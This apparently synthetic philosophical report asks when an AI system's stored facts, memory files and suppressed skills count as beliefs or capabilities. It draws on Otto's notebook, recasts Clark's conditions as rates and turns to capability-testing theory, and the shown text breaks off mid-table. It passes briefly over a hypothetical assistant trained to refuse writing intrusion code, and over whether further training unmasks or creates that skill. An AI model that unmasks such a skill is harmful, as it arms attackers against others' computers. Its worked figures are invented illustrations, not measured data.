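# Which Stored Capabilities of an AI System Count as Its Standing Dispositions

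## What is the difference between storing something and being disposed to use it?

A standing disposition is a lasting tendency or ability that something has even while it is not exercising it. A person who speaks Portuguese, for example, still has that ability while eating. AI systems have lasting tendencies and abilities too, but they also hold a good deal that seldom or never shows in their behavior, such as facts they fail to recall, skills they do not display, and tools they do not use. Some of this may be part of what the system believes or can do, and some may only be material from which a belief or an ability could be formed. Philosophers of mind have long drawn this distinction for people, and predicting what an AI system will do requires drawing it for AI as well.

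Imagine a chat assistant that correctly answers "Alan Stevenson" when a user asks who built the Skerryvore lighthouse. When another user asks which lighthouse Alan Stevenson completed in 1844, it wrongly names Bell Rock instead of Skerryvore. The assistant also learned from code in its training text how to write programs that break into other people's computers, and its developer then trained it to decline every request for such a program. The developer also connected a calculator to prevent mistakes in long multiplication, but the assistant works most sums out in words and uses the calculator perhaps one time in fifty.

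An assistant may store the information needed to say that Stevenson built Skerryvore, write the break-in program or multiply two eight-digit numbers, but storage alone doesn't show that it believes the first or can do the other two. Similarly, a kitchen may contain a cookery book, but nobody would say that the kitchen knows how to make a soufflé. Philosophers have proposed stricter tests, chiefly typical use, availability and endorsement. Applying them requires some idea of what the assistant consists of.

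### Weights, activations and scaffold

The assistant is built around a language model, a network of simple computing units joined by connections that each have a number, called a weight. The survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the standard account of how it runs. The network takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. After "To be or not to", the token "be" might have the highest probability. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

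Choosing the next token is called sampling. The software can always take the most likely token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same question may get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next, even though the network hasn't changed. The input text, called the prompt, usually contains the developer's instructions as well as the user's question. As the network processes a prompt, its units take on temporary values called activations. These differ with every text, while the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next.

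The weights get their values in two stages. Pretraining tunes them to predict the next token across trillions of words, and the resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then tunes them further on examples of good conversation and on answers that people have ranked. The imagined assistant's refusals come from this second stage. Anyone who has the weights can train them further, which can add new abilities as well as uncover existing ones.

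Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The philosopher Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that simply asking a model to think aloud can considerably improve its results on reasoning tasks. Newer systems produce the steps automatically. Each step becomes part of the text that the network processes next, so a fact the model did not state at first may appear a paragraph later.

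Shanahan (2024) insists in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that a bare language model does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system such as a chatbot. The surrounding software, or scaffold, can supply instructions, memory and tools. With a calculator as a tool, the network does not do the multiplication itself. It produces a request in an agreed format, and the scaffold passes the request to the calculator and puts the result back into the prompt.

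Scaffolds can also hold things that closely resemble beliefs and goals. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe the agents of Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants all run on a language model. The program keeps a file of each agent's observations in plain sentences, selects the important ones and feeds them to the model, which writes a plan for the day. One agent's starting description included the goal of a Valentine's Day party, and the agent invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. The goal was stored in the file, so the same model with a different file would not have planned the party.

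### Active states and standing ones

Philosophers call a belief occurrent when it is active in someone's current thinking and dispositional when it is in the background. Chalmers gives the example of a sleeper who believes that Paris is the capital of France while not thinking about Paris. He also proposes that in neural networks, activations carry occurrent attitudes and weights carry dispositional ones.

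In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) shows how a weight might do this. When a network processes the words "Michael Jordan plays", one part of it carries information about "Michael" forward to the position of "Jordan". There a layer combines the two names into a single internal signal for Michael Jordan, which passes through further weights and switches on signals for basketball and the Chicago Bulls. In the simplest case, one weight links the signal for Jordan to the signal for basketball. (The example is idealised, since real networks spread such signals over many units.) The link exists whether or not anyone has mentioned Jordan, so Beckmann calls it a standing disposition, though he leaves a careful defence of this mapping for future work.

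The mapping from stored associations to dispositional beliefs is a good guide to where to look for such beliefs, but it is far too generous as a rule for what counts as one. Beckmann argues that the same operation occurs in every kind of deep network. In one of his examples, a network that reads handwritten digits, a signal for "circle" might retrieve 0, 6, 8 and 9. If stored associations are dispositional beliefs, this network believes that eights contain circles. Someone might accept that, but then storage would no longer distinguish believers from anything else with trained weights.

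Stored associations can also be one-sided. Chalmers discusses experiments in which researchers altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which looks like the effect of a belief. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit seems to have linked some words to others in one direction only. The Skerryvore answer is one-sided in the same way. However, one failed question does not show that a belief is missing, because human recall is patchy too. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that some standing beliefs are easier to reach than others and that different cues bring them up differently.

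The mapping is also too narrow. The Valentine's party was a lasting goal held outside the weights. Chalmers also observes that a system believing some claim *p* arguably believes, dispositionally, "*p* or *q*" for any *q*. No network could store this endless list item by item. Whether being ready to form a belief amounts to having it is a separate dispute.

### What a disposition is

The standard example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass, which means roughly that the glass would break if someone struck it. *Dispositions* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the usual view that a disposition pairs a triggering condition (striking) with a manifestation (breaking). The simplest definition is a conditional: an object is disposed to do M when C if and only if it would do M if C came about. It doesn't matter how often C comes about, so a glass that spends a century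 in a cabinet is fragile the whole time.

The assistant is disposed to produce "Stevenson" when a user asks who built Skerryvore, but it is not disposed to produce "Skerryvore" when a user asks what Stevenson finished in 1844. These would be two dispositions with different triggers, so the assistant can have one without the other, which resolves part of the puzzle about Skerryvore. It is still hard to say how many such dispositions, and which ones, together make up the belief.

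A glass wrapped in packing material is a useful comparison for the break-in program. The wrapped glass does not break when struck, but most philosophers say that it is still fragile and that the packing masks its fragility. Some, including Sungho Choi, reply that the wrapped glass is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck *without packing*. Either description would fit the assistant if its refusals were like packing. But packing leaves the glass itself unchanged, whereas post-training changes the weights that would have to produce the program. Post-training may have masked the skill or damaged it, and we can't tell which from the refusal.

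The simple definition can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose a device senses when someone is about to touch a dead electrical wire and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct if touched, so the simple definition counts it as live, although it is dead. Similarly, if a tester trains the assistant on break-in programs to find out whether it can write them, the training may create the ability that the test then finds.

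Whether the assistant is disposed to use the calculator depends on which trigger we choose. When given a long multiplication, it mostly does not call the tool, but we can suppose that it nearly always does when told to. "It can multiply eight-digit numbers" does not specify which of these conditions is meant. Vetter, in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, would define a disposition by its manifestation alone, without a trigger, so that a fragile vase is one that can break easily. That fits ordinary talk about abilities fairly well, but we would still have to decide what counts as "easily", and it is not obvious whether an assistant that calls the tool one time in fifty does so easily.

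### What a system can do and what it tends to do

People who test AI systems draw a similar distinction. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. Both are dispositions in the sense just given. A system has a capability if some suitable set of conditions would bring it out, while a propensity shows in the situations the system ordinarily meets.

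Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. The standard model of a capability makes the chance of success

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where θ is the system's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *a* sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. At θ = *b* the chance is one half, and more ability never hurts. Propensities behave differently, because one can have too much of them. So the task gets a lower limit and an upper limit, and the chance of success is proportional to a product of two such curves:

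$$P \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and success is likely only when θ is between the limits. For example, a system might have to choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third. A reckless system takes the third and a timid one takes the first, even though both may be able to calculate these averages.

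To measure this, the team used prompts to raise and lower four propensities, such as risk aversion and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge, in models from six families. They wrote easy questions so that lack of ability would not affect the results. Propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone. The gain was uneven. Romero and colleagues report it for readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge, on tests where half the questions had no answer in the passage supplied, and they stress that many propensities are irrelevant to many tasks. The method also matters for identifying *standing* features, because if a prompt can change a propensity, the measured value describes the network under those instructions and is not determined by the weights alone.

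A capability can't be observed directly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully manifesting it. Millière and Buckner explain that inferring competence from performance can go wrong in both directions. A model may pass a test because the questions were in its training text, then fail when someone rewords them. It may also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The imagined assistant's refusals count as poor performance on break-in programs, but so far they don't show whether it has full competence or none at all.

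### Belief without a verdict on minds

Friedman and Duede (2026) conclude in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that there is no consensus on whether language models have beliefs, but we can study their dispositions without settling that question. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal, and Chalmers suggests treating such states as "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind. On the view that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call narrow dispositionalism, believing something is simply being disposed to act and think as if it were true. Other philosophers think belief also requires conscious experience. Both groups can still agree on what the assistant would do if someone asked about lighthouses.

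*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, by Chalmers, argues that the language models we talk to are best understood as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The blogger Congdon (2025) quotes the definition in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*: a system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes *p*, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Some philosophers hold that this is all there is to real belief, but Chalmers takes no side on that and just stipulates the term. This report uses "belief" in this thin sense from here on.

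Quasi-beliefs are easy to have, as Chalmers admits. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has them. But storing a fact is not enough. If a fact sat in the weights and affected no output under any conditions, an interpreter would have no basis for attributing it to the system, so it would not be a quasi-belief.

Congdon objects that quasi-beliefs are also flimsy, because they reverse as soon as a model is told to play a villain. On this view, what looked like a psychological state is really a prediction tied to its context. That is a fair worry about whether such beliefs are standing ones. But an actor's lines also reverse when the script calls for a villain, and no one concludes that the actor had no views. A change of answer under an instruction to pretend is therefore weak evidence against a standing belief, but nobody asked the assistant to pretend in the Bell Rock case. A change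 under an innocent rewording is stronger evidence. Even Chalmers thinks that a model whose verdict depends on how someone prompts it makes different judgments at different times and has no stable belief, or is at best in the in-between condition that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes in people.

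## Where do the tests of typical use, availability and endorsement come from?

The three tests come from a thought experiment about a man with a notebook. Clark and Chalmers (1998) used it in *The Extended Mind* to argue that some of a person's beliefs can lie outside the head. To make that argument, they had to explain what makes stored information a belief.

### Otto's notebook

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, hears about the same exhibition. He always carries a notebook, where he writes down new information and looks it up when he needs it. He finds the address there and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga clearly believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the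 notebook, because the entry plays the same role in his life as the memory does in hers. A twin of Otto who had written down 51st Street by mistake would walk to 51st Street.

Many people reply that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and that he formed a belief about the street once he had looked. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, calls this the "Otto 2-step" and answers that we could equally say that Inga believed her memory held the address, consulted it, and then formed a belief about the street. Nobody says this, because Inga uses her memory without having beliefs about it, and Otto is supposed to use his notebook just as unthinkingly. The answer depends heavily on this assumption about Otto. A tourist who looks up the address once in a guidebook does take two steps, and Clark and Chalmers would be much less willing to credit the tourist with a standing belief. One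 could also deny that anyone has standing beliefs, including Inga. Clark and Chalmers consider this extreme but consistent, and the philosopher Brie Gertler later reached a similar conclusion.

To explain why Otto's case seems so clear to them, they list four features of it:

1. **Constant use.** Where the information would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook.
2. **Direct availability.** He can get at the information without difficulty.
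3. **Automatic endorsement.** When he retrieves an entry, he accepts it straight away.
4. **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

"The Extended Mind" says that constant use, direct availability and automatic endorsement "certainly play a crucial role" in whether the entries in Otto's notebook count as his beliefs. It calls past conscious endorsement an arguable criterion, since a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering. A footnote adds that past endorsement and constant use may both make belief partly a matter of history. Anyone who wants to avoid this can drop past endorsement and read constant use as a claim about what Otto *would* do. An entry that becomes relevant once in ten years then still passes the test of constant use if Otto would consult it when needed,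 just as a glass in a cabinet is fragile because it would break if dropped.

The standards are also looser than the word "constant" suggests, because the information only has to be easily available in most of the situations where it matters. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower or in the dark, but Inga also keeps her beliefs when being asleep or drunk stops her from recalling them. Inga's friend Lucy has a poor connection to her own memory, and she still believes what she can retrieve. If she had to struggle to retrieve it, with mixed results, Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to call it a belief. They would also hesitate over someone who owns a Filofax (a paper organiser) but often answers "I don't know" without opening it. The more of the four features a case lacks, the less well the word "belief" fits it, and cases in the middle may have no definite answer.

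Clark later cut the list to three conditions, which he calls "rough-and-ready". The resource must be reliably available and typically invoked. The person must more or less automatically endorse what they retrieve, trusting it about as much as a clear memory. And the information must be easily accessible when required. The list no longer includes past endorsement, and it now covers availability twice, once for the resource and once for the information in it. Otto's notebook passes, as would a brain implant, while a book in Clark's home library doesn't. Google on a phone fails too, because Clark assumes that people scrutinise what they find there. But some people accept search results without scrutiny, and for them Google might well pass, since the conditions apply to a person's habits with a resource.

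### Part of Otto, or only connected to him?

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke that a pencil thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of inferring that an object is part of a thinker's mind from the fact that it interacts closely with the thinker, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract, for example, are closely coupled to the muscle but are not part of it. Similarly, a rock would not become part of someone's memory even if they carried it everywhere, used it often and trusted it completely.

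They think the nature of the thing itself decides the matter. They propose that thinking requires states with "nonderived" content, meaning content that doesn't come from a convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means something only because English speakers have agreed on what the words mean, while Inga's brain states have meaning without any such agreement. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so they don't treat their proposal as settled.

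Clark replies in the same volume that a single nerve cell in a monkey's visual system doesn't think either, though it is part of something that does. Coupling was supposed to settle when an object belongs to a larger system that thinks, not to make the pencil itself think. He holds that, for standing beliefs, what matters is whether the information is poised to guide behaviour. He answers the demand for nonderived content by imagining Martians who are born able to store pictures of printed pages and read them later. We would surely count that store as part of a Martian's mind, although it holds only conventional print.

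The reply answers the pencil objection, and I think its argument about the Martians is hard to reject. But it relies entirely on the three conditions to separate what belongs to a system from what the system merely uses, and the support for those conditions is mostly our reaction to the Otto case.

This dispute matters less for AI systems than one might expect. We can measure whether a language model with a memory file tends to warn a user about nuts, even if we haven't decided whether the file is part of a mind. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) take this approach when they apply the conditions to AI agents. They claim only that a fast enough store can fill the role of working memory in an agent, and they note that a reader who rejects the extended mind can still accept all their measurements. But the objection does mean we can't infer that a model that passes the tests with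 its file would also pass them without it.

### Dotto, who distrusts his own memory

Aizawa also attacked the endorsement condition on its own in a blog post, *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*. The post describes Dotto, an otherwise normal man who never trusts or relies on the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, even though they are always right. If memory requires automatic endorsement, Dotto has no memory for names, which seems plainly false.

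Chalmers answered in the comments that he and Clark had never offered necessary conditions. They had listed features that make Otto's case a clear one, much as we might list features that make Monopoly clearly a game, though other games can lack them. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf suggested instead that Dotto *remembers* that the woman in front of him is called Betty but doesn't *believe* it. A memory is an accessible trace of information, while a belief requires taking the information as true.

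Aizawa then changed the example to Dotto, who trusts his memory for faces until he reads an article and wrongly concludes that such memory is unreliable, suggesting that Dotto has the same memories before and after reading it. Aizawa also imagined two people, Dan and Doubting Dan, who get identical scores when they repeat lists of nonsense syllables, though Doubting Dan is convinced that he gets them all wrong. A psychologist would say that their memories are equally good.

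Both points seem right, and Weiskopf's distinction can accommodate them. The article changes what Dotto believes but not what he has stored. Doubting Dan *can* recall the syllables, whatever he thinks of his answers. So endorsement bears much more on whether someone believes what they have stored than on whether they can produce it. This matters for AI systems because their standing dispositions include abilities as well as beliefs.

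The endorsement condition may also be circular. If endorsing a claim just is believing it, then to say that Otto endorses what he reads in his notebook is only to say that he believes it. Chalmers accepts that endorsing a claim is more or less having an occurrent belief in it, but he sees no circularity in using occurrent belief to explain standing belief. That is reasonable for people, since we can usually tell what they believe as they speak. A language model's occurrent beliefs may be as hard to identify as its standing ones, so checking whether the system acts on what it retrieves would be safer.

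Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, argues that ordinary human memory fails most of the original conditions. People store things they never accepted, and much of what they have stored is out of reach at any given moment. They also don't automatically accept what they recall. They judge it by cues such as how detailed it is or how easily it came to mind, and they reject a good deal of it. Michaelian treats the conditions as criteria for memory, so someone who reads them as criteria for belief can dismiss part of this argument. The finding about endorsement is harder to dismiss. If people check what they remember and sometimes reject it, the same behavior in an AI system does not by itself show that the system doesn't believe what it stores.

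Wadham recounts in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind* that the philosopher Mark Sprevak constructed a counterexample to each of Clark's three conditions. One imaginary creature seldom uses its memories and can't reliably reach them, another runs a quick plausibility check on everything it recalls, and a third finds its beliefs difficult to access. Each still seems to have beliefs. Aizawa raises a more familiar case, in which a quiz player says the name of the teddy-bear-like Australian animal is on the tip of her tongue. She can't produce "koala", but many of us would say she knows it.

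Wadham points out that even if no single condition is necessary, some combination of them may be. A pen that has run out of ink is still a pen, and so is a pen that doesn't look like one. A drumstick is not a pen, because it lacks too many of the features at once. If belief works this way, it would be better to measure how far a system meets each test than to record only whether it passes or fails, which loses information.

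### The tests as three rates

None of these philosophers attached numbers to the conditions. The restatement that follows is this report's own:

- **Typical use** is the share of relevant situations in which the system consults the stored item.
- **Availability** is the share of those attempts in which it finds the item.
- **Endorsement** is the share of those successes in which it relies on the item, by acting or answering accordingly.

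Past endorsement drops out, because it concerns how an item got into storage and not what the system would now do with it. If *S* is a relevant situation and *C*, *F* and *R* stand for consulting, finding and relying on the item, then the chance that the item guides behaviour is

$$P(C,F,R \mid S) = P(C \mid S)\,P(F \mid C,S)\,P(R \mid F,C,S).$$

This is a rule of probability, so it holds even if the three steps affect one another. But all three rates have to come from the same set of situations, so we can't simply multiply a retrieval rate from a quiz about the user by a consultation rate from ordinary conversation.

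Suppose an assistant keeps a memory file with an entry saying that the user is allergic to tree nuts. The numbers in this example are invented. Agent A consults the file in 80% of the conversations where the allergy is relevant, finds the entry in 95% of those, and relies on it in 90% of the cases where it finds it. The entry therefore guides 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 68%, of its relevant replies. Agents B and C reach the same total with different rates.

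| Invented agent | Consults the file | Finds the entry | Relies on the entry | Allergy guides the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 90% | 68% |
| B | 100% | 95% | 72% | 68% |
| C | 95% | 72% | 100% | 68% |

A user who only counted dangerous recipes could not tell these agents apart. Agent A resembles the Filofax owner who sometimes answers without looking, but once it looks it behaves much as a believer would. Agent C resembles Lucy, with her poor connection to her memory: it trusts whatever it finds, but its search often comes back empty. Agent B always looks, and then sets the entry aside in more than a quarter of the cases where it has found it. It is treating the allergy more like hearsay, and on Clark's conditions it has the weakest claim to believe that the user is allergic, despite its perfect score for use. (If the user had mentioned outgrowing the allergy in exactly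 those conversations, setting the entry aside would be good sense and we should not hold it against the agent.)

The agents also need different repairs. Forcing agent A to consult its file every time would raise its total to about 86% (0.95 × 0.90) only if the entry were as easy to find in the conversations it currently gets wrong as in the others. The conversations it gets wrong may be the ones with no obvious mention of food, where a search would fail too.

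### What measurements of agents add

In Khan and Lipizzi's trials, agents saved up to 17 items to a very fast store during a task, then read from it exactly once, through a window that showed eight items. The facts they missed were all in the store, so fast access did not ensure that the agents used them. In a separate experiment, they fixed how much time an agent could spend on memory in each turn and varied only the speed of the store. When lookups took about a tenth of a millisecond, the agent needlessly repeated none of its 12 actions. When they took 110 milliseconds, it had no time for any lookups and needlessly repeated 7.2 actions on average. The stored information was the same in both cases, so a retrieval rate means little unless we also know how long each lookup took and how much time the agent had.

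The scaffold around a model can also consult the store. If it does so before every action, the rate of use is 100% by design, whatever the model would have done by itself. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes two settings in its benchmark for personal assistants. In one, the testers set when memory is used, and in the other, the assistant decides. Only the second setting can show whether the model itself tends to consult the store.

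Low reliance on memory can have causes other than distrust. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, had agents carry out tasks such as issuing a refund after the agreed amount had changed. In 55 episodes the search returned the correct, latest value, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them, or 55%. But this kind of search tends to return old values alongside new ones without marking which is current, so some of the 25 failures may have come from trusting the wrong entry. A human check also found that the scoring program had missed some cases where the agent used the value. The 55% comes from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, though a spot-check with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 reproduced the general pattern.

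An AI system sometimes seems to disregard a stored fact when it has actually failed to retrieve that fact. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) tested six memory systems by pairing direct questions with requests that depended on the same facts. In 21–27% of the pairs, the systems recalled the fact when asked but did not use it for the request. In 36% of the cases where a system left a fact unused, the fact had never reached the model's input, so the model could not use it.

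### Which situations count as relevant?

The rate of typical use depends on which conversations we count. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that agent A's 80% came from 100 conversations about meals. In 40 of them the user mentioned nuts or allergies, and the agent consulted its file every time. In the other 60 it did so 40 times. Now add 100 requests for foods such as macarons and marzipan, where nobody mentions nuts or allergies, and suppose that the agent consults its file in 10 of them. The same agent with the same file then has a rate of use of 100% if we count only the conversations that mention nuts or allergies, 80% over all the conversations about meals, and 45% over all 200 cases.

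Real systems show differences at least as large. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, tested six memory systems on 125 personal facts, each with a direct question and an indirect request. For instance, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and 38 sessions later asks for a macaron recipe, which calls for almond flour. The systems recalled between 76% and 100% of the facts when asked directly, but applied at most 14.4% of them on the indirect requests. The underlying model could usually make the connection, since it handled 84% of the same requests when the researchers put the fact straight into its prompt. In most cases the search had failed to retrieve the fact, because these systems search by resemblance and a note about an allergy doesn't resemble a request for macarons.

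By the three rates, the macaron failure is mostly one of availability, though a user would see only an assistant that never mentions the allergy when it matters. The 14.4% is also not an everyday figure. The team deliberately discarded 700 of its 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact too closely resembled the request.

*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) uses real conversations instead. Forty people talked to an AI diary companion over four months, and the researchers picked out 72 moments when a user referred back to something from an earlier session or tested the companion's memory. The model had every earlier turn in its prompt, so nothing had to be fetched from a separate store. It correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about the facts involved, but mentioned only 7.9% of those facts in its natural replies. That gap somewhat overstates the problem. When a user says that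 she will try the music the companion recommended, for example, a good reply need not list all the artists. On a more forgiving measure, whether the reply showed any memory of the topic, the model succeeded in 22.2% of the moments, which is still low.

Moments of this kind are also rare. Sumida and colleagues found that users referred to the companion's memory, or the companion brought up earlier sessions, in about 1.4% of user turns. An assistant could ignore its memory in all of those turns and still give sensible replies nearly all the time. Counting every turn as relevant would therefore make it look normal for the assistant not to use its memory, while counting only the turns where the user asks outright would make it look almost perfect at using it.

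A natural rule is to count a situation as relevant when the stored item would change the right answer. This deals well with cases where skipping memory is sensible. *Recall or Recheck?* (2026) describes agents that operate a phone and can search their memory or check the apps. Two strong agents consulted both in 98–99% of the tasks that depended on past information, but went straight to the apps in 21–41% of the tasks that needed only current information. Those omissions shouldn't count against them, because the current answer was on the phone.

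However, the rule is too strict as a standard for belief. A woman who knows that her friend is allergic to nuts and that macarons contain them may still bring a box to dinner. We would say that she didn't think, and few of us would conclude that she had never believed her friend was allergic. When we attribute a belief, it seems fairer to count only the situations in which we would expect a person with that belief to use it, which leaves out some of the macaron cases. But someone deciding whether to let the assistant plan meals should count every case, weighted by how often users will ask about it.

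## When does a model have a capability that it does not show?

Rates of use, availability and endorsement apply better to a fact in a memory file than to a skill that never appears. The imagined assistant refuses to write a break-in program, but this doesn't show whether it could write one. Saying that it can means that it would write one under other conditions, and it is hard to decide which conditions count.

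Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), adapt philosophical theories of human ability to language models. They hold, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed were it to try. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* has since adopted this definition. The definition fits how we talk about people, but it isn't obvious what it would mean for a network that predicts tokens to try.

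### Why one successful prompt is not enough

Harding and Sharadin begin with a simpler view, which they think most people who test models hold without stating it. On this view, a model can do a task if and only if it does the task reliably under some set of background conditions. Adding two-digit numbers, for example, is a task that consists of many queries, such as the pair 23 and 34. The background conditions include the prompt that turns each pair into text ("What is 23 + 34?") and the sampling method. They count only the network as the model, a choice they regard as largely a convention.

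They then set out three requirements for any account of capabilities. One is that success must be reliable. They imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, it would give the right one-token answer about once in 100,000 tries, but nobody would say it can answer questions.

Another is that an ability has to survive a bad performance. Kevin, the expert in their running example, can tell Ming vases from forgeries, and he doesn't lose this competence when the light is poor. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a similar case at the Chinese company Baidu. A model's score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, fell by almost half to 25.14 after a further round of training. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because the training had left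 out the signal that teaches a model to stop. The lower score was therefore poor evidence that it had lost some of its ability to reason. When the team restored the signal and trained on the same data, the score was 66.44, higher than before the round began. Strictly, the retrained network is a different model, so 66.44 doesn't measure the competence of the one that failed. The right answers in the failed model's overlong replies are better evidence of its competence.

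Designers of tests for people have a formula that covers both lucky successes and careless failures. *Position* (2025), a paper urging AI evaluators to adopt an explicit theory of capability, sets it out for questions such as 3 + 4 − 1, which requires both addition and subtraction. The chance of a right answer to question *i* is

$$P(\text{right}) = \begin{cases} 1 - s_i & \text{with the required skills,}\\ g_i & \text{without them,}\end{cases}$$

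where *s* is the chance of a slip and *g* the chance of a lucky guess. Suppose that half of all test-takers have the skills, that *s* is 0.1 and that *g* is 0.2. A right answer then raises the probability that someone has the skills from 50% to 82%, and a wrong one lowers it to 11%. For the break-in program, a model that has the skill but refuses 99 times in 100 has a slip rate of 0.99, and guessing a working program is practically impossible. A failure then lowers the probability from 50% only to 49.7%, so a refusal tells us almost nothing about the skill.

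The last requirement is that success must not be a coincidence. Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added the numbers. Nor has a model that is told to give a random number between 50 and 60 and happens to choose 57. Harding and Sharadin also cite real cases. The early language model BERT scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words. Its score dropped on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect. *Abilities* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that someone who rolls a six was, in a thin sense, able to roll a six, but this isn't the sense that matters when we ask what a model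 can do.

The simple view handles the random program and Kevin's bad light, but it can't rule out coincidence. A tester could write software that works out each sum and puts it in the prompt: "What is 23 + 34? The answer is 57." Under these background conditions, a model that can only copy would reliably give the right sum, so the simple view implies that it has the ability to add.

### What counts as trying

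Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model can do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which the following holds reliably across queries: if aiming at the task is the best explanation of the model's output, then the output succeeds. They call this aiming "trying", without implying that the network has a will. In probability notation (which is not theirs), let *S* be success, *T* an output that counts as trying, *B* a set of background conditions and *r* the reliability we demand. The simple view requires some *B* for which

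$$P(S \mid B) \ge r,$$

while their view requires some *B* for which

$$P(S \mid T, B) \ge r.$$

Refusals lower the first probability and can leave the second unchanged.

They test for trying by changing the prompt, since a good explanation of an output should also predict what the model would do with a different prompt. An output counts as aiming at the task if it changes in response to relevant changes to the prompt and stays the same under irrelevant ones. Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. Replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change, so a model that is adding should give a different answer. Asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" is an irrelevant change, so the answer should still be 57. A model ordered to output 57 also gives 57 for 24 + 34, so it isn't trying to add. A model that picks a whole number from 50 to 60 at random, with equal probability, fails the test for irrelevant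 changes. If the tester replaces the plus sign with the word "plus", it repeats 57 only one time in eleven.

A model can count as trying even when its answer is wrong. This is deliberate, but it means that some outputs aimed at something else also pass. A model that multiplies gives 782 for 23 and 34, and 816 for 24 and 34, however the tester words the question, so it passes the test for trying to add. If it could add but misread the question, counting 782 as a failed attempt would understate its ability. Harding and Sharadin would look for a change that distinguishes failed addition from multiplication. Replacing the numbers with 24 and 33 would work, because the sum is still 57 but the product becomes 792.

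Testers need similar care with a prompt that contains its own answer. If the tester changes 23 to 24 but leaves the supplied answer at 57, a model that is only copying will still output 57 and fail. It will pass if the tester's software also updates the supplied answer to 58.

A change in the output shows only that the model can tell two questions apart. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that competence requires this ability, because a system that can't distinguish two inputs must get at least one wrong if no response is right for both. But the ability isn't enough for competence, since a system can distinguish two questions and answer both wrongly. Harding and Sharadin also admit that their test doesn't suit every task. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the text is relevant, which leaves few irrelevant changes to try. In such cases a tester may have to study what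 happens inside the network.

### The test as a procedure

To evaluate a model on this account, a tester would:

1. Decide what counts as an instance of the task and as success, and write many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions and run every query under each.
3. Check each output for trying, by a test chosen in advance, and discard those that fail it.
4. Conclude that the model can do the task if, under at least one set of conditions, the remaining outputs reliably succeed, and that it can't if there is no such set.

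A tester can only ever try some of the possible prompts, so a negative verdict is always provisional.

The invented figures below show the effect of discarding outputs. A tester gives the imagined assistant, which can't use its calculator, 1,000 multiplications of eight-digit numbers under each of four prompts. Outputs that don't count as attempts are always wrong, except where the prompt supplies the answer.

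| Prompt | Attempts | Correct attempts | Success when trying | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 500 | 300 | 60% | 30% |
| Solved examples first | 900 | 540 | 60% | 54% |
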